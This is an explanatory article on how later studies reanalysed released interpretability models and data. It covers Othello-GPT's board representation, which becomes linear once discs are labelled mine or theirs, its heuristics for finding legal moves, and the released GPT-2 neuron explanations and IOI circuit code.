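# Reanalyses of released interpretability models and data that revised the original claims

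## What was released, and what a reanalysis can show

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, are set by training on examples. The people who train it choose the examples and the layout of the calculation, but not the procedure the network ends up following, which is hard to work out from millions of weights. Researchers who think they have identified part of that procedure publish a paper, and some also release the weights, code or data behind it so that others can examine the same network.

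Three releases from 2022 and 2023 led to follow-up studies that corrected or narrowed the original claims. The first is Othello-GPT, a small network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The second is a collection of short descriptions, written by OpenAI's GPT-4, of what the neurons in the older language model GPT-2 respond to. The third concerns a group of components in the smallest version of GPT-2. Its discoverers reported that these components enable the model to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task they named indirect object identification (IOI).

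All of these networks are transformers. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use the same architecture (Barez, Wu et al., 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

### How a transformer computes

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The sentence about Mary and John has fourteen tokens, counting the comma. In Othello-GPT, each token is a move. There are 60 possible moves, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start). The network never receives a picture of the board.

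The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Othello-GPT uses 512 numbers per token. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers communicate by reading from it and writing to it. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vector after n layers is a plain sum,

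hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ),

where h₀ is the starting vector, and a and m are the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP parts. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask how much any one component put into it.

Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. At every position, a head assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, reads from them in proportion to those weights, and adds a transformed version of what it read to the current position. At the final "to" of the example, a head can put most of its weight on "Mary" and bring information about that name to the position where the model makes its prediction. Different weight matrices determine which positions a head reads from and what it copies from them, so researchers can study the two separately.

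Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time. An MLP layer expands the residual vector into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, passes each number through a fixed nonlinear function, and maps the result back into the residual stream. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all. A neuron's value on a given token is its activation, and researchers use the same word for any other number or vector the network computes on the way to its output.

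The nonlinear function treats each neuron separately, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to, even though many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, by contrast, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to study its coordinates individually, so researchers look for directions, which are particular weighted sums of the coordinates.

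After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula (softmax) turns logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Mary" is 1 higher than the logit for "John", the model gives "Mary" about 2.7 times the probability of "John". Work on the IOI task relies on this logit difference, the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. A circuit is the part of the network that researchers claim carries out one such task. They specify it as a list of components or of the connections between them.

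### Reading information out, and testing whether the network uses it

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's activations. For Othello-GPT, the input is the 512-number vector after a given layer, and the property is whether a certain square is black, white or empty. A linear probe computes one weighted sum per class and picks the class with the largest. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, so it can detect patterns that no single weighted sum captures. The researcher trains the probe on some positions and measures its errors on others. The researcher also chooses the labels, and this choice can change the conclusion. The later revision of the Othello-GPT result came from labelling discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white.

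An accurate probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it, because the probe and the original network are disconnected, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, the paper that introduced Othello-GPT, noted that probes beat chance even on an untrained copy of the network, since random weights preserve some information about the input moves. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed in controlled synthetic tests that a probe could extract a property with high accuracy even when the task did not require it.

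To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change an activation during a run and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Li and colleagues adjusted Othello-GPT's activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a board with one square altered, then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Activation patching, which needs no probe, copies a chosen activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Ablation removes a component's information by overwriting its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input.

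Researchers must choose the replacement value. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, the paper on the IOI circuit, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) argued against using zero, saying that it is arbitrary and that later components may rely on the usual average. They instead took averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which keeps the grammatical information but removes information about which name appears twice. Others varied such choices when they recomputed the circuit's scores.

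A small experiment by Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, shows how a network can contain readable information that it doesn't use. They trained an image transformer to count black shapes on a grid. The network splits each picture into patches, treats each patch as a token, and takes its answer from an additional summary token. It answers 2 for a picture with shapes A and B, and 1 if B is erased.

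In the last layers, a linear probe could read the total count from the token of a single shape with more than 90% accuracy. But when Huang and Chang copied shape A's activation at that depth from the two-shape run into the one-shape run, the answer stayed at 1. The network no longer used the count in that token, probably because the answer was already fixed in the summary token. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from A's token, yet copying its activation across changed the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of artificial images on one trained network, so their results show that such mismatches happen but not how common they are.

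Language models show the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that only the probe relied on disrupted the probe's reading but did not change the model's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes to form hypotheses and confirming them by other means, such as interventions. However, a patch that changes the model's answer shows only that the activation has influence, not what information it carries.

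### The three releases

Li and colleagues claimed that Othello-GPT, trained only on lists of moves, forms an internal nonlinear representation of the board and uses it to predict legal moves. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, claimed that GPT-4 can explain what individual neurons respond to and can score each explanation by using it to predict the neuron's activations and comparing the predictions with the real values. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads are mainly responsible for GPT-2 small's performance on the IOI task, and that they work by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the one that remains.

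| Release | Network under study | Released artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, 2022 | An 8-layer transformer that Li and colleagues trained themselves | Code for training, probing and intervening; weights of the network and of the probes; championship and synthetic game records |
| Neuron explanations, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, with weights public since November 2019 | An explanation, a score and activation records for each of 307,200 neurons; code for explaining and scoring |
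| IOI circuit, 2022 | GPT-2 small, with weights public since February 2019 | Code for all the paper's experiments; no new weights |

The Othello-GPT release is the most self-contained. Users can download the trained network from its repository, likenneth's *Othello World*, instead of running the training, which uses eight GPUs by default. The game records consist of about 140,000 championship games and nearly 24 million synthetic games of random legal moves.

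OpenAI's neuron release consists mostly of computed outputs. According to the project's readme, which Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability* page reproduces, the record for each neuron includes the text passages that activate it most, samples from several lower ranges of activation, and a random sample. An outsider can therefore check an explanation against ordinary text as well as against the neuron's strongest responses. Because OpenAI had already published GPT-2 XL, an outsider can also run the network and intervene on its neurons. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4, which generated the explanations. The released code calls whichever models OpenAI's paid interface offers, so anyone can study the stored explanations, but regenerating them depends on the company's products.

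OpenAI had released GPT-2 small, the 124-million-weight network studied in the IOI circuit paper, more than three years before the paper appeared. The new material was the code, which the readme of Redwood Research's *Easy Transformer* repository describes as "a one-time code drop". The underlying software later became TransformerLens, a general library for inspecting and editing activations. In February 2023, the researcher Neel Nanda released a version of Othello-GPT that runs in it.

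### Replication, reanalysis and retraining

There are several ways to check a published result, and the usual terms for them overlap. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) classify them by whether the data and the analysis stay the same. They call work "reproducible" if repeating the same analysis on the same data gives the same result, and "robust" if a different analysis of the same data does. In interpretability the network itself is part of the data, so it helps to have separate terms for repeating a procedure, testing something new on the same network, and training another network.

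A replication repeats the original procedure, as in TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook that contains an attempt to replicate the IOI analysis. A failed replication can expose a misreported number or a result that depended on an undocumented setting. Success is only weak evidence that the procedure was sound because, as Pineau and colleagues warn, shared code can contain mistakes. For example, OpenAI announced in August 2023 that it had computed the activations in its neuron data with a slightly different nonlinear function from GPT-2's. For GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had added to the release that July, the median error was 0.009, and one value in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. Anyone who had rerun the scoring on the stored records would have used the incorrect activations.

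In a reanalysis, researchers use the same released weights, code or data to answer a different question or apply a different measure. If their conclusion differs from the original one, variation between training runs cannot explain the difference, because the network is identical. This makes a reanalysis well suited to refuting claims that something is absent. For example, if a paper concludes that a network has no simple linear representation of the game board, a single linear probe that works on the same weights refutes that conclusion. The original measurements may all still be correct, but they support a different conclusion. A reanalysis cannot show whether either conclusion holds for any other network.

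Testing whether a finding holds beyond one trained network requires retraining. Two networks with the same design and data still differ, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish claims about one trained network from claims about the procedure that produced it. To make claims about the procedure testable, they trained the language model BERT 25 times, with each run taking about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. If retrained networks lack a structure that the first one had, the claim about the procedure fails, but the claim about the first network still stands. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) departed further from the original Othello-GPT by training seven language models of different designs on Othello.

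According to *Position* (2026), researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 small typically do not know whether it also exists in GPT-2 medium or in a copy trained from another random start. Most models are released with only one training run. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) suggests open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2 to researchers who want to compare several runs. The Mistral project also released ten retrained versions of GPT-2 in 2021, with snapshots from different stages of training, according to Sellam and colleagues.

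## Othello-GPT: relabelling the board made the representation linear

Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board. Play starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs along several lines, and the same disc can change colour many times in a game. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but a reader has to replay the game to find out who holds them.

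Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only on lists of moves would form an internal representation of the board. They trained Othello-GPT, which has eight layers with eight attention heads each, on 20 million synthetic games. On games it had not seen, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A copy trained on championship games instead had an error rate of 5.17%.

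Memorised games cannot explain how rarely the model predicts illegal moves. Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of Othello's four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, yet the copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

### The evidence for a nonlinear board

Li and colleagues then trained probes on each layer to classify every square as black, white or empty. The linear probes did badly, with a lowest error rate of 20.4%, after the third layer. Linear probes on an untrained copy of the network had error rates of 26.7% to 28.9%, so training the network had reduced the error by only five to seven percentage points.

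Probes with one hidden layer did much better. Their error rate was 11.3% after the network's first layer and fell to 1.7% after the seventh. On the untrained copy, the hidden layer made little difference and the error stayed above 25%, which suggests that the probe was not simply computing the board from leftover information about the moves. When Li and colleagues repeated the probe training 100 times from different random starts, the error rates had standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points, so the differences were not due to chance. They concluded that the network represents the board and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

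Their intervention relied on the nonlinear probe. Suppose the probe reads board B from an activation x, and the researcher wants it to read B′, which differs in one square. A loss function L measures how far the probe's output p(x) is from B′. Its gradient shows how a small change in each of the 512 numbers in x would affect that loss, so the researcher can move x a small step in the direction that reduces it:

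x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here α is the size of the step, which the researcher repeats several times. Li and colleagues did this at the position of the latest move, starting after the fourth layer. They let the network compute the next layer from the edited activation, edited the result, and continued in this way to the eighth layer. Later layers also take in information from earlier positions, which the edit does not change. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its old colour, and the new colour persisted only after further edits.

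They measured success by taking as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, then adding the number of illegal moves included to the number of legal moves missed. They tested 1,000 positions that can arise in play and 1,000 that cannot. With the edits, the network averaged 0.12 errors on the possible positions and 0.06 on the impossible ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without them. The network's predictions therefore depended on whatever the edits had changed.

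### How Nanda found the mine/theirs labels

The linear representation hypothesis, a common assumption in interpretability, holds that networks represent each property of their input as a direction in activation space. It is plausible because a network consists largely of matrix multiplications, which can easily read off a direction. Othello-GPT looked like a counterexample because linear probes could not recover the board, yet edits through a nonlinear probe changed the network's moves.

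Another possible explanation was that the network represented some simpler properties linearly and the probe's hidden layer computed the colours from them. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted this in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, one of the original paper's authors, who expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

In March 2023, Nanda used the released weights to show that the representation is linear, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The main results took him about 20 hours. He was suspicious of the original method because it used gradient descent, which can push a network into states far from its normal operation. He thought much simpler tools should have worked if the researchers had understood the representation.

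Nanda began with activation patching. He took the first 30 moves of a game and made a second version with a different final move, which changed the square C0 (his numbering starts from 0) from legal to illegal. He then copied the activations of individual neurons from one run into the other. Copying a single neuron's activation in the sixth layer recovered 75% of the difference in the logit for C0.

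Nanda looked at the positions where this neuron was most active. When Black was about to move, it responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2. When White was about to move, it responded to a black disc on D1 and a white disc on E2. In both cases, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held the player's own. C0, D1 and E2 are consecutive squares on a diagonal, so this arrangement makes C0 a legal move if it is empty, and the neuron did raise the logit for C0. However, the neuron sometimes stayed inactive when the pattern was present.

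This suggested to Nanda that linear probes had failed because the players take turns. To test the idea, he kept the labels black, white and empty but trained one linear probe only on positions with Black to move and another only on positions with White to move. Both were almost perfectly accurate. The Black-to-move probe also worked fairly well on White's turns if he swapped its answers for black and white, although it was less accurate in the corners. The two probes had learned nearly opposite directions.

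Nanda left out the first and last five moves of each game, where the network behaves differently, so his task was somewhat easier than the original. He also discarded games in which a player had to pass. Later probes trained on complete games were just as accurate, so neither choice explains the result.

### Colour as a product of two signs

A little algebra shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let c be the colour of a disc, +1 for black and −1 for white. Let t be the turn, +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Ownership, o, is their product:

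o = c × t

It equals +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("theirs"). Since t × t = 1, the relation also works in reverse, c = o × t. Anyone who knows who owns a disc and whose turn it is can work out its colour. There are four cases:

| Player to move (t) | Owner (o) | Colour (c = o × t) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | Mine (+1) | Black (+1) |
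| Black (+1) | Theirs (−1) | White (−1) |
| White (−1) | Mine (+1) | White (−1) |
| White (−1) | Theirs (−1) | Black (+1) |

Suppose that the network has one direction for o and another for t, but none for c. A linear probe for colour can then only compute a weighted sum,

s = a·o + b·t + k,

and answer "black" if s is positive and "white" if it is negative. The two black cases require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0. Adding these inequalities gives k > 0. The two white cases require −a + b + k < 0 and a − b + k < 0, which add up to k < 0. No choice of a, b and k can satisfy all four.

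The best weighted sum would get three of the four cases right, but the usual probe training does not find it. If all four cases are equally common, the standard loss is lowest when a, b and k are all zero. The probe then gives black and white the same probability for every disc, however much data it is trained on.

A small hidden layer solves the problem. A standard hidden unit, called a ReLU, passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs 0 for a negative one. Let one unit receive o + t and another receive −(o + t). Their outputs add up to |o + t|, which is 2 if the two signs match and 0 if they differ. Subtracting 1 gives the colour:

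c = |o + t| − 1

Two hidden units per square are therefore enough. This kind of rule is an exclusive or (XOR), a textbook example of a function that a single weighted sum cannot compute. Nanda suggested that the original nonlinear probes had learned it, though he did not examine their internals to check.

The equation also explains his two separate probes. When Black is about to move, t is +1 and colour equals ownership, so a probe for colour finds the ownership direction. When White is about to move, colour is the negative of ownership, so the probe finds the same direction with its sign reversed. A single linear probe trained on both kinds of position gets contradictory examples, which cancel out.

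This account also requires the network to represent whose turn it is. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) trained a new network of the same design on 5 million games and found that a linear probe could read the player to move with more than 99% accuracy. When Baldwin added the direction for the other player after an early layer, the following layers built up a board with the owners of the discs roughly swapped. That network therefore uses its record of the turn to compute the board.

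Whose turn it is usually depends only on whether the number of moves so far is odd or even. But a player with no legal move has to pass, which reverses the pattern. Baldwin therefore based the mine/theirs labels on whose turn it actually was instead of switching them after every move.

### The probe results compared

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, turned the blog post into a systematic study of the same released network. They trained the new linear probes on up to 3.5 million games, although about 100,000 training samples were enough in practice, and tested them on 1,000 others. The table compares their accuracy with that of the colour probes, in per cent. Each row is one point in the network, named as in the paper:

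| Activation | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰ | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| x¹ | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| x² | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| x³ | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| x⁴ | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| x⁵ | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| x⁶ | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| x⁷ | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, the linear probe reaches 99.6% accuracy, slightly better than the best nonlinear probe for colour. The linear probe for colour never exceeds 75%.

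The linear colour probe's 75% accuracy is barely better than the roughly 73% that a probe would achieve by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of each disc at random. After n moves the board holds n + 4 discs, so an average of 47% of the squares are empty over the 59 positions that the network processes in a full game. Empty squares are easy to recognise, because a square outside the centre is empty until someone plays there. The 75% is therefore what one would expect if the probe detects which squares are empty and almost nothing about colour.

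Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, made a more demanding comparison, using the released network and 1,000 new random games. Garg trained classifiers that had no access to the network. Their inputs recorded when each square was played and by which player, but ignored all flips. The classifiers correctly labelled 80% of squares as black, white or empty, while a linear colour probe on the network scored 74%. With mine/theirs labels, the classifiers scored 81% and the linear probe 99%, which closed 92% of the gap between the classifiers and perfect accuracy. Since the classifiers lack only the flips, the network must represent the effect of flips in a form that a linear probe can read.

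The two Othello-GPT papers number layers differently. Li and colleagues number their activations from 1 to 8, by the layer the network has just completed. Nanda and colleagues number theirs from 0 to 7 and define x⁰ as the vector before the first layer. This fits the two colour columns in the table. For example, the nonlinear probe's 88.6% at x¹ is almost identical to the 88.7% that Li and colleagues found after the first layer.

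The mine/theirs column seems to start one layer later than the others. Before the first layer, the vector contains information about only the latest move, and Nanda and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that a probe at that point can tell empty from occupied squares just 76.8% of the time. A probe that also has to identify the owner cannot be right 90.9% of the time there.

Results from another network support this reading. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer version and numbered the layers from 1. Their linear mine/theirs probe was 90.8% accurate after layer 1 and 99.5% accurate after layer 6. These results closely match the mine/theirs column if the column's first value belongs to layer 1. It is safest to compare the highest values in each column, because a shift in layer numbering does not change them.

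The two papers also report different baselines for untrained networks. The error rates in the original paper correspond to an accuracy of 71% to 73% for linear probes, while Nanda and colleagues give 34% to 37%. Always answering "empty" would be right 47% of the time, so a properly fitted probe should not score as low as 35%. Nanda and colleagues' baseline is therefore probably too low, and it makes the linear colour probe on the trained network look much more informative than it is. The comparison between the colour and mine/theirs probes does not depend on this baseline.

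The choice of labels also matters in models other than the released one. In the network that Hazineh and colleagues trained, linear colour probes stayed at about 75% accuracy in every layer. According to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), linear probes on chess-playing language models had succeeded with mine/theirs labels and failed with white/black labels.

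### Editing the board by adding a vector

If the mine/theirs directions are the ones that the network itself uses, it should be possible to change a square without a gradient search. Nanda and colleagues edited the activation with a single addition:

x′ = x + αp

Here p is the direction the linear probe learned for the desired state of a square, and α sets the size of the change. They added the "mine" direction for a square to turn an opponent's disc into one belonging to the player about to move, and the "empty" direction to erase a disc. They did this once at each layer, whereas the gradient method needs several steps at each layer it edits.

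They adopted Li and colleagues' way of counting errors and ran 1,000 test cases, with these averages:

| Edit | No intervention | Gradient method | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

For flips, the two methods differ by about 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and Nanda and colleagues describe them as equally effective. The success of vector addition is more significant than this difference, because the method can only move the activation along a line that the probe fixed in advance. Gradient descent can adjust all 512 numbers in any combination, so it might find a change that alters the predictions for some reason unrelated to the board. If the "mine" direction were only correlated with ownership, there would be no reason to expect that shifting the activation along it would make the model predict the legal moves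 of the altered board.

Erasing discs provided a further test, because discs never leave the board in Othello and so the training games never show an occupied square becoming empty. The network's predictions still matched the altered board almost perfectly.

In his first attempts, described in the blog post, Nanda reversed the activation's component along the mine/theirs direction after a single layer and checked a handful of examples. The predictions changed in the right way, but he had to adjust the size of the edit from case to case, and the model tended to give newly legal moves lower probabilities than moves that had been legal all along. He considered this the weakest part of his investigation. The later benchmark, with edits at every layer, resolved most of that concern.

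Nanda and colleagues found that the network changed its predictions only if they edited enough layers. They suggest this is because information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream, or because later layers partly undo the edit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers write parts of the board while others are already reading it. On this view, an edit at a single layer should have a partial effect, as it did in Li and colleagues' original experiments.

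Single-layer edits can work well in similar networks. In Baldwin's network, adding one vector per square after layer 4 flipped two discs and produced nearly perfect predictions. But the directions for different squares overlap somewhat. In another of Baldwin's examples, flipping the disc on A1 also flipped the one on B2, and the network then gave a low probability to a move that should have been legal.

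Hazineh and colleagues found that editing the board representation worked best in different layers from reading it. Edits worked mostly in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where their probes were close to their most accurate. In a one-layer network they also trained, a linear probe could read much of the board, but editing that representation did not influence the network's moves.

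### What was revised and what stood

Nanda and colleagues reproduced the original measurements. When probes classified squares as black, white or empty, linear probes performed poorly and nonlinear ones exceeded 98% accuracy. The first paper's two main conclusions also remained valid: Othello-GPT forms a representation of the board and uses it to make its predictions. Nanda wrote that his results slightly strengthened the case for these conclusions, because he had reached them with simpler methods that could mislead in fewer ways.

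Two directions per square are enough to represent the board, one that separates empty from occupied squares and one that separates "mine" from "theirs". This finding revised the conclusion of Li and colleagues, who had inferred from the linear probes' high error rates that any internal board "does not have a simple linear form".

The first paper was wrong to describe the network's representation of the board as "nonlinear in an essential way". Once the player to move is known, labelling pieces by owner gives the same information as labelling them by colour, and the network represents ownership linearly. The second paper, which Wattenberg also co-wrote, states that its results "do not contradict" the first. That is true of the measurements and of the narrower claim about colour, since nobody has found a linear representation of black and white in the network.

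One could object that almost anything becomes linear with the right choice of labels. Wattenberg contributed an analogy to the second paper that makes a similar point. Suppose a network calculates the force of gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects, and one of its neurons holds the squared distance. A researcher would call the representation nonlinear when looking for distance but linear when looking for squared distance. The paper concludes that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

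There is evidence that ownership is a more natural choice for the network than colour. The rule for legal moves is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "theirs", so the network needs only one version of it instead of one for each colour. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to every other move, and so collect the moves of one player. In Hazineh and colleagues' network, such heads made up about three quarters of the attention heads in layer 2 and more than 99% in layers 3 and 4. The successful edits also show that the network's later layers respond to the mine/theirs directions.

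*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later tested for a second linear copy of the board that the probes might have missed. A linear board probe after layer 5 was 99.4% accurate. After the researchers removed the probe's directions from the activations, a newly trained linear probe was 33% accurate, no better than a random choice among three answers. A second linear copy at that layer is therefore unlikely, but a nonlinear one is still possible because the new probe was also linear.

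By 2026 researchers were treating the linear board as a starting point. For example, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for structure shared by the directions that the probes learn, which are separate for each square even though squares and owners are distinct concepts. The linear board still does not fully explain how Othello-GPT chooses its moves, because late in the game the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its full board is correct.

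## Othello-GPT: what the linear board state leaves unexplained

The linear directions let researchers trace which parts of Othello-GPT produce its board state. Because the residual stream is a sum, a linear probe's output, unlike a nonlinear probe's, can be split into contributions from each attention head and MLP layer. Nanda and colleagues used this decomposition to work out part of how the released network computes the board.

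### Tracing the board to its sources

Empty squares are the simplest case. Discs never leave the board, so the network only has to carry a record of all earlier moves to the current position, which attention heads in the first layer can do.

Nanda and colleagues used the weights alone to check whether first-layer heads mark played squares as not empty. They took the vector for each move, passed it through the matrices that determine what a head copies, and compared the result with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, averaged −0.862 over the 60 playable squares, so the heads write something close to "not empty" when a square is played. Right after these heads, a probe could tell empty from occupied squares 98.9% of the time, up from 76.8% before them.

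Some of these first-layer heads collect only one player's moves. Nanda and colleagues compared 4,569 partial games containing the move A4 with versions in which another move replaced it. Different heads registered A4 as filled depending on which player had moved there. This gives the network an initial estimate that each disc belongs to the player who placed it, which is wrong if the disc now shows the other colour.

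The network also has a direction for each square that encodes whether the latest move flipped the disc there. Nanda and colleagues trained a probe to detect these flips. Most squares don't flip on a given turn, so they scored the probe with F1, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms, and the score peaked at 97%. They then subtracted the direction for one disc that had just flipped and checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal without that flip. It made 0.486 errors on average, compared with 1.686 when they changed nothing. The subtraction worked less cleanly than editing the board directly.

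A flip direction is surprising to find in a transformer. Othello-GPT can't keep a board in memory and apply the flips after each move, as an ordinary program would, because a layer can read from earlier positions only what they computed before that layer. The finished board from the previous move exists only in the later layers, so the early layers that would need it can't read it. Updating the board one move at a time would take about 60 layers, and the network has eight.

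### Legal moves before the full board

If the network first computed the board state and then used it to find the legal moves, the board should be correct at an earlier layer than the moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues applied their board probes after every layer and recorded the first layer at which all 64 squares were right. They also applied the network's output matrix after every layer, as if the computation had stopped there, and recorded the first layer at which the top predictions matched the legal moves.

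From about move 30, the model's legal-move predictions were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board state decoded by the probes. This became more common as the game went on. In a growing share of late positions, the probes did not find a fully correct board in any layer.

Requiring a probe to label all 64 squares correctly is a strict standard. A probe that is right on 99.5% of squares, with independent mistakes, gets the whole board right only about 73% of the time. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried requiring only 90% of the squares, or only the squares that make each legal move legal. The legal moves still came before the board state in many end games, so a few irrelevant errors on the board cannot explain the result.

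One possible explanation is that endgames allow shortcuts. Few squares are empty by then, and it becomes more likely that all of them are legal moves. The network represents which squares are empty from the first layer, and could combine this with simple clues, such as whether a square is on the border, without working out who owns every disc.

However, the network still uses the board late in the game. Nanda and colleagues edited the network's internal board state in 1,000 positions after move 30. Measured against the altered board, its predictions averaged 0.112 errors with the edit and 1.988 without it. They proposed that the network contains several circuits for predicting legal moves, some of which don't need the full board. Alternatively, a single process could refine the prediction gradually, with early layers producing a rough prediction and later layers using the board to correct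 it. The order in which correct answers appear does not show which explanation is right.

It is also unclear why the board becomes less accurate. The network's shortcuts may work well enough without a perfect board, or it may have learned the shortcuts because it computes late boards poorly. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the probability the released network gives to illegal moves over 1,000 games. This probability grew as the game progressed and reached 7.1% at move 58. That somewhat favours the second explanation, since good shortcuts should have kept the figure low.

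### Smaller networks and larger edits

Hazineh and colleagues trained new networks with one to eight layers to see how much of this depends on size. Even a network with one layer and one attention head predicted a legal move about 95% of the time, and the larger ones exceeded 99%. A network with four layers and one head per layer responded to edits much like the one with eight layers and eight heads, but the one-layer networks did not. This suggests that a network does not have to be very large to use its board state.

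Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits worked best early in the game and had less effect later. They suggested that late in the game the network might rely on "surface statistics", meaning correlations between moves that do not reflect the state of the game. This seems to conflict with the low error rate that Nanda and colleagues achieved in end games, but they edited all the layers, while Hazineh and colleagues edited one at a time. If the network has several routes to the legal moves late in the game, an edit to one layer could easily leave some of those routes intact.

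Baldwin tested a much larger edit in his own network, replacing the whole activation at the latest move rather than adding a vector for one square. He calculated the 512 replacement numbers by running the linear probe in reverse on a board from a different game. This erased everything the network had computed at that position except what the probe could express. In about 28,000 tests, the edit worked best after the fourth or fifth layer, where the network's predictions often came close to the legal moves on the substituted board. When the edit was made earlier, the network mostly rebuilt the original board from the preceding moves. Editing after later layers erased what the network had already computed about the legal moves.

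This is strong evidence that the middle layers mostly pass on the board state, but weaker evidence that each square has its own separate direction. Baldwin found that directions overlap more when their squares are neighbours.

In another experiment, Baldwin trained a network on games whose players usually moved towards a favourite corner. A probe identified the corner with 99% accuracy, but a similar probe on the network trained without such players reached 93%, because the corner can be guessed from where the discs are. When Baldwin tried to change the favourite corner, he also disturbed the network's representation of the board, and he never fully reversed the network's preference. An accurate probe can therefore find a direction that mixes two concepts, even in a network that represents the board linearly.

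### One rule or many local ones

The linear board state does not explain how the network computes the board or turns it into legal moves. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) searched the released network for a general rule for flipping discs, like the one a person can apply anywhere on the board. They instead found many small rules, each tied to a particular part of the board.

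For example, one neuron in the second layer acts on four squares in a line. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron shifts the model's internal board towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. A neuron in the first layer inhibits this neuron if nobody had played on B4 before. The rule does not apply when the pattern is shifted elsewhere on the board.

The rule is also only approximate. It checks that B4 and C4 are occupied but not whether the move trapped the discs there, so it can wrongly mark discs as the opponent's. Later layers then have to correct the mistake. This fits a pattern that Lin and colleagues saw in many games, where the network's reading of a square switched back and forth over several layers before settling.

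Lin and colleagues found a similar mechanism for choosing moves. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs in a line can make a move legal. They found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly, with each neuron covering moves on one square. Neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75% of the patterns. The diagonal neuron that first led Nanda to the mine/theirs labels is of this general kind.

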